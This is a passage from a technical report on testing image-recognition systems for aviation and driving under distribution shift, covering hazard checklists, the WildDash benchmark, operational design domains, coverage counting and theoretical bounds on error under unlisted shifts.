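In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues adapted the checklist to semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a label such as "road", "person" or "sky". They built a dataset from YouTube dashcam videos, choosing frames from many countries that showed hazards on the list.

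They could not find enough real images to test each hazard separately, and it was often impossible to tell which hazard an image showed. Blur, for instance, can come from motion or from poor focus. They therefore merged the entries into ten groups according to their effect on the picture:

- blur, including compression artefacts
- unusual road surfaces or coverings
- lens distortion
- the car's own bonnet in view
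- objects hidden by other objects or cut off by the edge of the image
- overexposure, including glare
- particles, such as fog, rain and snow
- underexposure, including night
- unusual examples of a known class
- dirt, raindrops and reflections on the windscreen

Each image has a severity of "none", "low" or "high" for every group. Segmentation is scored by intersection over union (IoU): the number of pixels that both the model and the correct answer assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Averaging over the classes gives the mean IoU, or mIoU. The impact of a hazard is then:

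Impact = 1 − min(mIoU_low, mIoU_high) / max(mIoU_low, mIoU_none)

If a model scores 60% on images without glare, 50% with a little and 30% with a lot, the impact of glare is 1 − 30/60, or 0.5. (The paper prints "none" and "high" the other way round, but this must be a slip, since the impact would then be zero for any model that got steadily worse.)

An impact score can help developers find a weakness, but it is not a controlled comparison, because images with fog also differ from images without it in country, camera and traffic. The samples are also small. The benchmark has 141 ordinary test images, and Murschitz (2018), in *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems*, puts the minimum at just over 15 images for each hazard and severity.

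The benchmark also includes 15 negative test cases, images whose pixels a segmentation system should mark as invalid instead of reporting roads and pedestrians that are not there. Some are corrupted images of road scenes, for example with inverted colours or cut into pieces and rearranged. Others show an aquarium, an anthill or a black screen with an error message.

Negative cases are hard to score. An upside-down street still contains a street, and a system that labels it correctly has arguably done better than one that returns no label. Zendel and colleagues accept that the boundary between ordinary and negative cases is ambiguous, and they consider a right-or-wrong score inappropriate. Negative cases are still a useful addition, because ImageNet-C, in which every image belongs to one of 1,000 classes, contains nothing like them.

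*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) describes a much larger second version of WildDash, which keeps the negative tests. According to the WildDash website, this version has 4,256 public images and scenes from more than 100 countries.

### Requirements based on human performance

A checklist names hazards but does not state how severe a hazard a system should be able to handle. The runway detector's results under noise showed how much the choice of severity matters. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes human performance as the standard, so that a change to an image that does not affect people's performance should not affect the system's.

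The researchers started from a later edition of the checklist with 1,470 entries and kept 954 as safety-related. They dropped the entries about the algorithm, the number of cameras and changes over time, because altering a single image cannot represent them. They then looked for matching software effects in ImageNet-C and a popular image-editing library, which together offered 50 different effects. Of these, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of those could be varied smoothly. Many of the 31 matched the same entries, so keeping one effect per entry left only eight: frost, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and changes in brightness, contrast and two aspects of colour.

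Eight entries are less than 1% of the checklist's 954. Many of the others are probably near-duplicates or very rare, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between these counts, but standard software effects clearly cover only a small part of the checklist.

Hu and colleagues compared different effects on one scale using visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of picture quality that equals 1 when an altered image looks as good as the original. They defined visual change as 1 − VIF, or as zero if the alteration was invisible or improved the picture. About 2,000 online participants saw photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. Their accuracy fell significantly once visual change reached 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur, close to the maximum of 1.

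Within these limits, a system must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, and its answers must stay the same as often as they do for barely altered images. The second requirement needs no correct labels, so engineers could check it on unlabelled pictures from the field.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but they did better than that suggests. ResNet-50's accuracy at telling cars from other things fell only from 99.5% to 99.1% under Gaussian noise. The statistical test is also much stricter for models than for people. People count as unaffected unless a drop is detectable, whereas a model must demonstrate that there is no drop. A model whose accuracy did not change would fail that test about 95% of the time. Some failures were substantial, though. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, contrast changes lowered one model's accuracy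 from 99.4% to 91.3%.

ImageNet-C's most severe frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise stop short of what people can tolerate, while its brightness changes go further. Model rankings also depended on the measure used. One CIFAR-10 model ranked second of seven for accuracy on JPEG-compressed images but last for keeping its answers the same.

The limits found with this method apply to one task and one kind of image, so the developers of a runway detector would have to run their own experiment, ideally with pilots. They might also want the detector to work in conditions where pilots cannot see the runway, in which case human performance is too low a standard.

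### Completeness and learned mistakes

Zendel and colleagues set out to create "an exhaustive checklist" and to make test datasets complete by including every relevant hazard from it. But they conclude that the list is "not considered final", and they planned to add lessons from tests and from systems in use. The list had 947 meaningful entries in 2015 and, by Murschitz's count, about 1,500 by the end of 2018. Some of this growth may come from a change in counting, since the 2017 version still reported 947 entries although its identification numbers already ran past 1,300. Zendel concedes in the introduction to the thesis that test data can never completely match the open world.

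Several experts worked through the same combinations separately, so the overlap between their lists could have given an estimate of how many hazards they all missed. Suppose one expert finds 60 hazards and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The second expert has found half of the first one's hazards, which suggests that 50 is about half of the total, so there are about 100. Together they have found 80, leaving about 20 to find. The published papers report only the merged list, so nobody can do this calculation for CV-HAZOP. The estimate would probably be too low anyway, since experts with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards.

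A more basic limit is that defining a hazard as a loss of information leaves out mistakes made on clear images. The Florida landing system briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway, although nothing in the light, the air or the camera had hidden the river. The mistake depended on what the network had learned about how runways look. Similarly, a network that had seen runways only among green fields might miss one in a desert, even in a flawless picture.

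The checklist entry "The algorithm's models are incomplete" covers both examples, but it would also cover almost any mistake by any network, and it doesn't help a tester decide which picture to take. An analyst could also add "runway surrounded by sand" under one of the parameters for objects. But the physics of light and cameras, which explains why glare is dangerous, gives no reason to pick sand from the thousands of other possible backgrounds. The experiments on the checklist do little to settle how much this matters, because most of the stereo algorithms in them were designed by hand and did not learn from examples.

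In the WildDash paper, Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that the causes of a learned system's errors are often hard to trace. Their remedy is to tag test images carefully and see which tags go with failures. This can reveal a learned weakness without anyone understanding the network, but only if someone has tagged the relevant feature. The group for unusual examples of known classes is a sensible place to look.

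## Operational design domains as lists of conditions

A corruption suite or a hazard checklist lists things to test, while an operational design domain (ODD) also limits use. Leaving heavy snow out of a corruption suite means that nobody knows how well the runway detector works in it, but if the makers leave heavy snow out of the ODD, the crew must not rely on the detector in those conditions, so its performance there matters much less.

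An ODD sets clear limits only on the attributes it mentions. Suppose an ODD allows rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour and does not mention the state of the ground. Rain of 5 mm an hour is clearly forbidden, but it is unclear whether a flooded runway under a dry sky is allowed. Nobody could literally apply a rule that forbids everything unlisted, because every scene has features that no list mentions, such as the colour of the grass. In practice, an ODD forbids unlisted values of listed attributes and lets unlisted attributes vary freely.

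### The road-vehicle taxonomies

The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to J3016, a standard on levels of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. J3016 defines an ODD but leaves designers to decide which conditions to describe. Two later standards, PAS 1883 (British Standards Institution, 2020) and ISO 34503 (2023), supply a vocabulary for these conditions. Both sort them into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (such as other traffic).

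The table shows the PAS 1883 attributes that matter most for a camera. The limits in the last column are examples, since the standard leaves each designer to set them.

| Group | Attributes | A limit that a designer might set |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Wind, rainfall, snowfall | Rain of no more than 2.5 mm an hour |
| Particulates | Mist and fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, sea spray, volcanic ash | Visibility of at least 4 km |
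| Illumination | Daylight, including the sun's height and direction; night or low light; cloud cover; artificial light | Sun at least 5° above the horizon |
| Road surface (part of scenery) | Wet, icy or snow-covered road, standing water, mirages | No standing water |

Designers who worked through this table for a runway would find both the low sun and the wet surface from the imaginary landing. But the two conditions are in different groups, and nothing in the taxonomy links them.

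ISO 34503 also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions a system may meet. Cappi and colleagues explain that nobody can fully specify the target domain. Designers try to bring the ODD as close to it as they can, and must make sure the system is switched off outside the ODD.

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), the safety engineers Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik argue that a sufficient list must cover more than weather and road types. A self-driving car must also recognise objects and events, carry out manoeuvres and cope with its own faults, and any of these can interact with the others. With 20 operating conditions, 30 kinds of object, 15 manoeuvres and 5 faults, taking one item from each list would give 45,000 combinations. Koopman and Fratrik offer their own long lists as a starting point, not as a complete set.

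### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the idea in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue came out in March 2024. The paper uses one list of conditions for the whole system, called the operational domain, and a more detailed version, the ODD, for the part that contains the trained model. Developers use the ODD to select training data and later to monitor the data the system receives in flight. EASA calls a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for adequate data.

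Under EASA's guidance, data are complete if they cover the ODD, and representative if each parameter also has the right distribution. A set with one foggy image and 10,000 clear ones might be complete but would not represent a foggy airport. EASA also expects developers to check the model's stability across the whole ODD and its robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for computer vision. The robustness tests should include some out-of-distribution inputs, so testing extends beyond the ODD. The test images should ideally be real, with synthetic ones added where appropriate.

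It is much less clear how a developer should demonstrate completeness. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's demand for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" and points out that no standard method exists for showing it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also notes that EASA does not specify the tools or processes to use.

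EASA's rules are unfinished. It proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. This issue extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to systems that work with little or no human involvement.

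The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, are writing it together and consulted on a draft in August and September 2025. Their slides from that August, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication. The page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027.

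### From a landing to a dataset

Cappi and colleagues show what the work involves for a camera-based landing system. They use LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset of synthetic images and real landing footage, and start from the geometry of an approach. Six parameters describe where the aircraft is and which way it points:

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
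| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

The team then narrowed the ODD. The runway must have the standard stripes at its threshold, the aircraft must be on the approach to only one runway, and the whole runway must be visible. They also limited the ODD to clear daylight without clouds or rain, because Google Earth Studio, which generated the images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. When they later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, they no longer needed this restriction. A reader who finds "clear daylight only" in an ODD might therefore wrongly assume that somebody had studied the danger of clouds.

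The conditions also conflict, though each looks sensible until they are checked together. The team measures distance to the aiming point, which is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. At 0.08 nautical miles, or 148 metres, the aircraft has already crossed the start of the runway, so a forward-facing camera cannot see the whole runway.

Next, the developers translate the conditions into properties of images. Weather becomes ranges of contrast and brightness, and distance becomes size. In a simple camera model, the width of the runway in pixels is:

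w = f·W / D

Here f is the focal length in pixels, W is the runway's width and D is the distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide is about 16 pixels across at 3 nautical miles and 49 pixels across at 1 nautical mile. A dataset with no runways narrower than 30 pixels would therefore leave out the far part of the ODD, even if it covered many airports.

The team also sorts visible features by how they should affect the model's answer. A runway's four-sided shape and main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the model must work without them. The colour of the surrounding land should make no difference. A fourth list, which developers can build from the model's false alarms, contains features that rule a runway out, such as the central divider of a motorway. This list records learned mistakes, which CV-HAZOP handles poorly, but developers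 can add to it only after the model has made an error.

Finally, the team wrote data requirements and checked LARD against some of them. The training positions filled the whole approach cone, and the airports were spread around the world. Most of the boxes around runways were larger than 25 by 25 pixels, but few were very large, so the last moments before landing may need more images. In the real footage, runways tended to appear towards the bottom right of the frame, apparently because of where people had mounted cameras in the cockpit.

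Cappi and colleagues checked representativeness by comparing the training set with the test set, which they assumed represented the ODD faithfully. If both sets lack wet runways, this check will miss the gap. Comparing synthetic with real images might have exposed it, but the team left that comparison to future work.

### Counting combinations

Even a short ODD has many combinations of conditions. Suppose the landing system's designers choose five attributes with four values each:

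| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Sun's height | Below 5°, 5–15°, 15–30°, above 30° |
| Sun's direction | Ahead, behind, left, right |
| Runway surface | Dry, damp, wet, standing water |
| Visibility | 4–6 km, 6–8 km, 8–10 km, above 10 km |
| Markings | Fresh, faded, covered in rubber, partly missing |

Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testers can save a lot of work by covering every pair of values, such as "sun below 5°" with "wet", instead of every combination. There are 10 ways to pick two of the five attributes, and each gives 16 pairs of values, for a total of 160. One image covers 10 pairs, and a well-chosen set of 16 images covers all 160 exactly once.

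With full pairwise coverage, every pair of listed values appears together in at least one image, so the set would catch a failure that always occurs with a low sun and a wet surface. But the imaginary landing needs three values together: a low sun, a sun ahead, and a wet runway. Only one of the 16 images has the sun both low and ahead, and the runway in that image could have any of the four surfaces. The 16 images cover 160 of the 640 possible triples, or a quarter.

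For ordinary software, testing pairs of values can expose most failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, report that in a NASA database system 67% of failures depended on a single value, 93% on at most two and 98% on at most three. Neural networks may not fail in the same pattern, because their mistakes do not come from individual branches of code.

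One image per combination is also very little evidence. If the detector fails on half of the images with a given combination, a single test has an even chance of missing the problem. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, testers need 29 different images in a row without a failure for each combination. That comes to 464 images for the 16 combinations and 29,696 for all 1,024. Stefani and colleagues similarly call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

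One proposed method aims to shorten the list without skipping anything dangerous. Developers merge related parameters, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide the rest into bins, with finer bins where the risk is greater. Every remaining bin must then contain at least one test. The method was applied to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Four of its five variables, divided into 100, 32, 32 and 60 steps, give about 6.1 million combinations. The method cut the space to be checked by roughly 60%, for example by using the fact that two aircraft far apart in height cannot collide within a few seconds.

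The savings would probably be smaller for a camera, because the laws of motion determine which encounters are dangerous, but no comparable law rules out combinations such as a low sun after rain. Developers could estimate from weather records how rare each combination is, but Stefani and colleagues warn that this shortens the list only if the regulator agrees to ignore unlikely combinations. Rare combinations are also the most likely to be missing from the training data.

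### Conditions that nobody named

All of this counting depends on attributes that someone has already chosen. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) explain what happens when an attribute is missing. They describe an ODD as a region in a space of parameters and classify data by their position in that space. Their example is a model for take-off that accepts speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

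| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the region | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | Several parameters are at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Outlier | Outside the region | Mach 0.5 at sea level |
| Inlier | Inside the region only because of a data error | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
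| Novelty | Inside the region only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in warmer air than the training data assumed |

An outlier can expose a mistake in the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so designers who set that speed as the limit either meant to exclude them or forgot a requirement. A monitor can detect this kind of outlier because the speed is above the limit. Novelty data are harder to detect because every listed parameter has an acceptable value. Kaakai and colleagues concede that monitoring may not detect them, because if designers had known which feature to watch, they would have put it in the ODD.

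The imaginary landing is a case of novelty under the LARD conditions. The aircraft is on a normal approach in clear daylight without rain, and the runway has its stripes. The landing is inside the ODD unless glare counts as blocking the view.

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers harm that systems cause without any part breaking. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, varied simulations and long periods of driving, and add any they find to the known group. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, which evidence can support, but not that they have found every hazard.

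That evidence requires many test landings. If an unknown hazard occurs once in 100,000 landings, a programme of 10,000 landings has about a 90% chance of not encountering it. After 30,000 landings without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, if future landings resemble the tests. Tests conducted entirely in a dry region provide very little evidence about wet runways.

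### Deriving the conditions from data

If experts forget conditions, perhaps recorded operations can supply them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose building the ODD from states in which a system has already operated. Each recorded state xᵢ gets a bell-shaped score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as:

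α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded states each give a new condition a score of 0.5, its combined score is 0.75. A condition is inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold that the developers set using held-out records. If they also have examples of forbidden conditions, the method shrinks the nearby bells until those examples score below a chosen limit.

The researchers tested the method on two collision-avoidance systems whose true ODDs they knew, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical-manoeuvre system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test conditions the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the true ODD for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one when the threshold was set to exclude about 10% of states like those on record. This was largely because the records did not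 cover much of the true ODD. A system with such an ODD would be switched off much of the time if it often met conditions unlike those on record.

The method follows the data more closely than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. When the researchers left out the records from one region, the convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points there. The new method accepted 4%, or 0.6% once it had examples of the forbidden region.

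Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting ODD shows where data are dense rather than where operation is safe, so it includes dangerous conditions if they are in the records. They also note that they have not tested the method on conditions that change between development and use. A further difficulty for vision is that somebody has to choose which parameters to record, since the method only finds which combinations of them occur. If nobody recorded whether the runway was wet, the ODD cannot include that condition, however much data there is.

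### Can restrictions replace completeness?

The main objection to relying on an ODD is therefore that it covers only attributes someone thought of, and can be enforced only for those a monitor can measure. The Florida landing system's ODD required clearly visible markings. That requirement would be hard to enforce, even though it seems to cover every kind of glare, because a monitor would have to judge visibility from the same glare-affected image as the detector and could make the same mistake. Software that flags unfamiliar images might help, but it makes its own errors.

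Defenders of ODDs can reply that the list need not be complete if the limits are tight and the system switches off when it reaches them. This reply has merit because one limit can remove many hazards that nobody has named. The Florida system's 5° minimum for the height of the sun is an example. On a flat, wet surface, the mirror image of a sun straight ahead appears as far below the horizon as the sun is above it. On a normal 3° approach, a sun at 3° puts the brightest glare on the aiming point. With the sun at 5°, the glare does not reach the runway until the aircraft is about 750 metres from the aiming point, although a rough surface spreads the reflection, so some glare would arrive earlier. The limit would give considerable protection against glare from wet tarmac even if nobody had considered that hazard when setting it. It is also easy to enforce with a clock and a position, and around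 the equinox at 50° north it would rule out only about an hour of operation a day.

Limits on place can help even more. Restricting the system to approaches to known runways would have kept the Florida system from mistaking a river for a runway. If the ODD named each approved runway, developers could test the system at every one, and an unfamiliar desert background would no longer matter. EASA (2026) encourages this thinking in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators by suggesting that applicants be asked what their system should not be used for.

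Fixed limits make the system less useful, and switching it off outside them is safe only if something else can take over. At 130 knots, an aircraft covers the last 3 nautical miles in about 83 seconds, which is enough for an alert pilot but perhaps not for a crew that has come to depend on the system. Fixed limits also do little about changes at an approved runway during permitted hours, such as fresh paint, building work or a new patch of tarmac that holds water. Kaakai and colleagues suggest watching the model's output for these cases, since an impossible answer can reveal a problem that the input did not, although this check would miss a runway position that is wrong but plausible.

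## What theory says about shifts that are not on the list

A perfect score on a list of shifts does not logically imply anything about other shifts. To see why, let L be the set of all images that show a listed shift, together with all ordinary images, and let y(x) be the correct label for image x. Now define a classifier g:

g(x) = y(x) if x is in L; otherwise g(x) = any label except y(x)

The classifier g is right on every image in the list and wrong on every other image. Lengthening the list doesn't rule out such a classifier unless the list comes to include every image. Nobody could program g exactly without knowing all the right answers, but a close approximation is easy to write. A program could store the labels of a suite's test images and answer "no runway" for every other image. It would pass the suite and then miss almost every runway in service.

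The level claim fails because g's error rate is 0% on listed images and 100% elsewhere. The ranking claim also fails. Compared with a detector that is right 80% of the time everywhere, g does better on listed images but worse on all others. The completeness claim fails because all of g's errors are on images outside the list.

An engineer could fairly object that nobody would train such a classifier, but this objection relies on knowledge of how training works, which the test score does not provide. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, similarly says that the purpose of theory about new distributions is to make the assumptions explicit, not to promise extrapolation that works for every distribution.

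Ruling out strange classifiers is not enough either, because *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that a learner can be unable to identify the right rule even with only three candidates. For any image, at least two of three yes-or-no rules must give the same answer, so some pair of rules agrees on at least a third of all possible images. If the training images all come from those on which the pair agrees, no learner can tell which of the two rules is right, however many images it sees.

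For example, one rule might call any long strip with painted stripes a runway, and another might accept any long strip with two clear ends. Both rules would give the same answers on a million pictures of striped runways and empty fields, but different answers on a picture of a river with two bridges. The theorem shows only that some bad split between training and test images exists, so real splits may not be like that. Still, it means that a guarantee must depend on how the listed images relate to the unlisted ones, as well as on the kind of model.

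### Overlap between old and new images

Yang and colleagues also give a positive result. If every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, a learner can pick out a nearly correct rule from a finite set of candidates, given enough examples. Overlap of this kind also lets testers convert an old error rate into a new one. Let p(x) be the probability of image x in the tests, q(x) its probability in service and e(x) the chance that the model gets it wrong. Under covariate shift the correct labels stay the same, so e(x) does too, and:

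Error in service = Σ q(x)·e(x) = Σ p(x)·[q(x)/p(x)]·e(x)

Testers can therefore estimate the error in service from the old test images by giving each one the weight q(x)/p(x). *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits this use of weights to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. Here is an invented example for the runway detector, with images grouped by condition:

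| Condition | Share of tests | Share of service | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and clear | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 10% |
| Fog | 15% | 20% | 1.33 | 20% |
| Wet runway, high sun | 5% | 30% | 6 | 40% |

The error rate is 13% in the tests and 21% in service. Now suppose that a tenth of landings in service have a low sun on a wet runway, which never occurred in the tests, and that the other three shares shrink in proportion. The weight for the new condition is 0.10 divided by zero. No test image shows this condition, so the weighted sum leaves it out and the estimate falls from 21% to 18.9%. The true error rate could be anywhere from 18.9% to 28.9%, depending on how often the detector fails in the new condition.

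This is a severe problem for systems that must rarely fail. If the permitted error rate is one in 10,000 landings, untested conditions must occur in fewer than one landing in 10,000, unless we have another reason to trust the detector in those conditions.

Conditions that are very rare in the test set also make the estimate unreliable. If only one of 1,000 test images shows a wet runway but wet runways make up 30% of service, that image gets a weight of 300, and the detector's result on it alone can move the estimate by 30 percentage points. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that weighted estimates vary widely when the overlap is thin, and that the method does not apply unmodified when there is no overlap. The 2026 paper on density ratios relaxes the usual assumption that the weights have an upper limit, but the ratio must still exist, so its method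 can't handle conditions that are missing from the test set entirely, though it can handle rare ones.

Testers can't calculate q(x)/p(x) for individual photographs, since the same photograph almost never occurs twice. *Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models under shift, names complex, high-dimensional data and missing overlap as the two main challenges for reweighting. Grouping images by condition, as in the table, makes the calculation easy but assumes that the error rate within each group is the same in the tests and in service. If the test pictures in the "wet runway" group all had a high sun, and nobody had recorded the sun's height, the calculation would give the wrong answer without any sign of a problem.

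### Closeness

Perhaps a new condition is harmless if it is similar enough to the old ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, made this idea precise for classifiers that choose between two answers. If h is any classifier in a class H, then:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the error rate on the old images (the source) and ε_T(h) is the error rate on the new ones (the target). The distance d depends on H, the class of classifiers. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the old images and some fraction of the new ones, and half of d is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

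Suppose a network that decides whether an image crop contains a runway errs on 5% of the old crops. Suppose also that the rate at which any two classifiers under consideration disagree changes by at most 8 percentage points between the old and new crops, and that one of these classifiers errs on 1% of the old crops and 2% of the new ones. Then the network's error rate on the new crops is at most 5 + 8 + (1 + 2) = 16%.

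Every term after the first requires data from the new condition. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled pictures, roughly by training a classifier to tell old pictures from new ones. The harder they are to tell apart, the smaller the distance. Measuring λ also requires labels. For a shift that nobody has seen, developers have neither the pictures nor the labels, so they cannot calculate the bound before the shift occurs.

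Even when pictures from the new condition are available, the bound is often too loose to use. A large network can probably learn to separate foggy pictures from clear ones almost perfectly, which would bring half of d close to 1 and the bound close to 100%. Estimating d from samples also adds an error term that grows with the VC dimension of H (the largest number of images that classifiers in H can label in every possible way). With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled pictures from each condition, this term alone is 68 percentage points at 95% confidence. Networks with millions of weights usually have much higher VC dimensions.

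It is not safe to ignore λ. People can recognise a runway in both kinds of picture, but that does not show that the class H contains a classifier that does well on both. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which ignoring λ is disastrous. In it, 2,000 points lie on a line, alternately new and old. The correct answer is "yes" for all 1,000 new points and "no" for all 1,000 old ones. The available classifiers answer "yes" to everything left of some cut-off and "no" to the rest.

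Such classifiers can barely separate the two sets of points, so d is tiny. The shift is formally a covariate shift because no point belongs to both sets. Yet any classifier that is perfect on the old points is wrong on at least 999 of the 1,000 new ones. The same paper shows that reweighting training examples to resemble the new data can greatly improve learning in one task and badly damage it in another, even though the available data look the same in both.

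Closeness offers somewhat more support for the ranking claim. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains that a small divergence of a similar kind keeps classifiers in roughly the same order. If one detector beats another by 8 points on the old images, and the shift can change that lead by at most 5 points, the first detector stays ahead by at least 3. But developers can't apply this reasoning to an unseen shift, because they don't know how much it can change the lead.

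Developers can work around the missing data by treating a known condition as if it were unknown. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) trains on all known conditions except one. It bounds the error on the held-out condition by the error on the others plus terms for the mismatch between the held-out condition and the others. Developers can check this bound for fog if they have foggy pictures. Applying the result to glare also requires assuming that glare differs from the known conditions about as much as fog differs from the others.

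### Random samples of failures

The overlap between two experts' lists is one clue to how much they have both missed, and a random sample of failures is another. Suppose the operators of a landing system log 200 failures in service and sort them into kinds. Some kinds occur many times, but 18 occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is:

Number of kinds seen exactly once / number of failures = 18/200 = 9%

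The method dates to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). If one failure is removed from the log at random, the chance that its kind does not appear among the other 199 is exactly 18 in 200. If the failures are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the next failure has nearly the same chance of being a kind not yet in the log, so the method uses that figure as its estimate.

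The margin of error is wide. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable distribution, the estimate's average squared error is about 0.61/n, where n is the number of failures. With 200 failures, the typical error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 4% or 14%. With 2,000, the typical error would be under 2 points.

The 9% is also a share of failures, not of landings. If the system fails on one landing in 1,000, a new kind of failure should occur on about nine landings in 100,000. The estimate does not indicate how serious the new failure would be. It depends on how finely the operators sort the log. If they describe every failure in enough detail, all 200 will be unique and the estimate will be 100%.

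Good-Turing estimation cannot measure what ImageNet-C leaves out. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of an unseen kind as the fraction of observations whose kind has occurred exactly once. If each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions counts as one observation, the estimate is 100%. If each corruption counts once at each of its five severities, the estimate is 0%. Neither figure is a valid estimate of what is missing, because the designers chose which corruptions to include and how many times, rather than sampling them at random.

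A service log is much closer to a random sample, but the environment can change. Suppose the operators collected their 200 failures in a dry summer, and in autumn a fifth of failures involve wet runways, which had caused none before. The first autumn failure then has a 0.8 × 9% + 20%, or about 27%, chance of being a new kind. Repairs also change the distribution. If the developers fix the most common kinds, which made up half of all failures, the new kinds rise from 9% to 18% of the remaining failures, although they are no more frequent per landing.

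Dependence between failures can also make the estimate too low. If fresh paint at one airport confuses the detector on six landings in one afternoon, a kind of failure that might have occurred once in a random sample occurs six times. Failures that nobody notices are missing from the log.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the same reasoning to conditions instead of failures. It extends the estimate from conditions missing from the data to conditions with too few examples for a model to be reliable. Engineers set the minimum number of examples. The estimate could help developers decide where to collect more pictures.

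### Can a system learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

Developers who can't list every shift could instead train a system to flag any input unlike its training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigated when this is possible in principle. Their system trains only on familiar images, then must classify familiar images correctly and flag any image that belongs to none of the known classes. They call detection learnable if some training method, given enough images, gets as close as desired to the lowest error rate its class of classifiers allows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

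One of their theorems assumes that inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, and that there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar images. Under these assumptions, detection is learnable if and only if the class of classifiers meets a compatibility condition. For each familiar distribution and any margin ε > 0, the class must contain one classifier that is within ε of the lowest possible error both on the familiar images and on each unfamiliar distribution that could accompany them.

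Whether a model can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on which unfamiliar distributions could occur. If every distribution is possible, detection is not learnable for any class of models that can give both answers, "familiar" and "unfamiliar". One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. A grey strip in a blurred crop might be a runway, which is familiar, or a road, which is not. The best answer depends on how often roads will appear, which cannot be estimated from training data that contain no roads.

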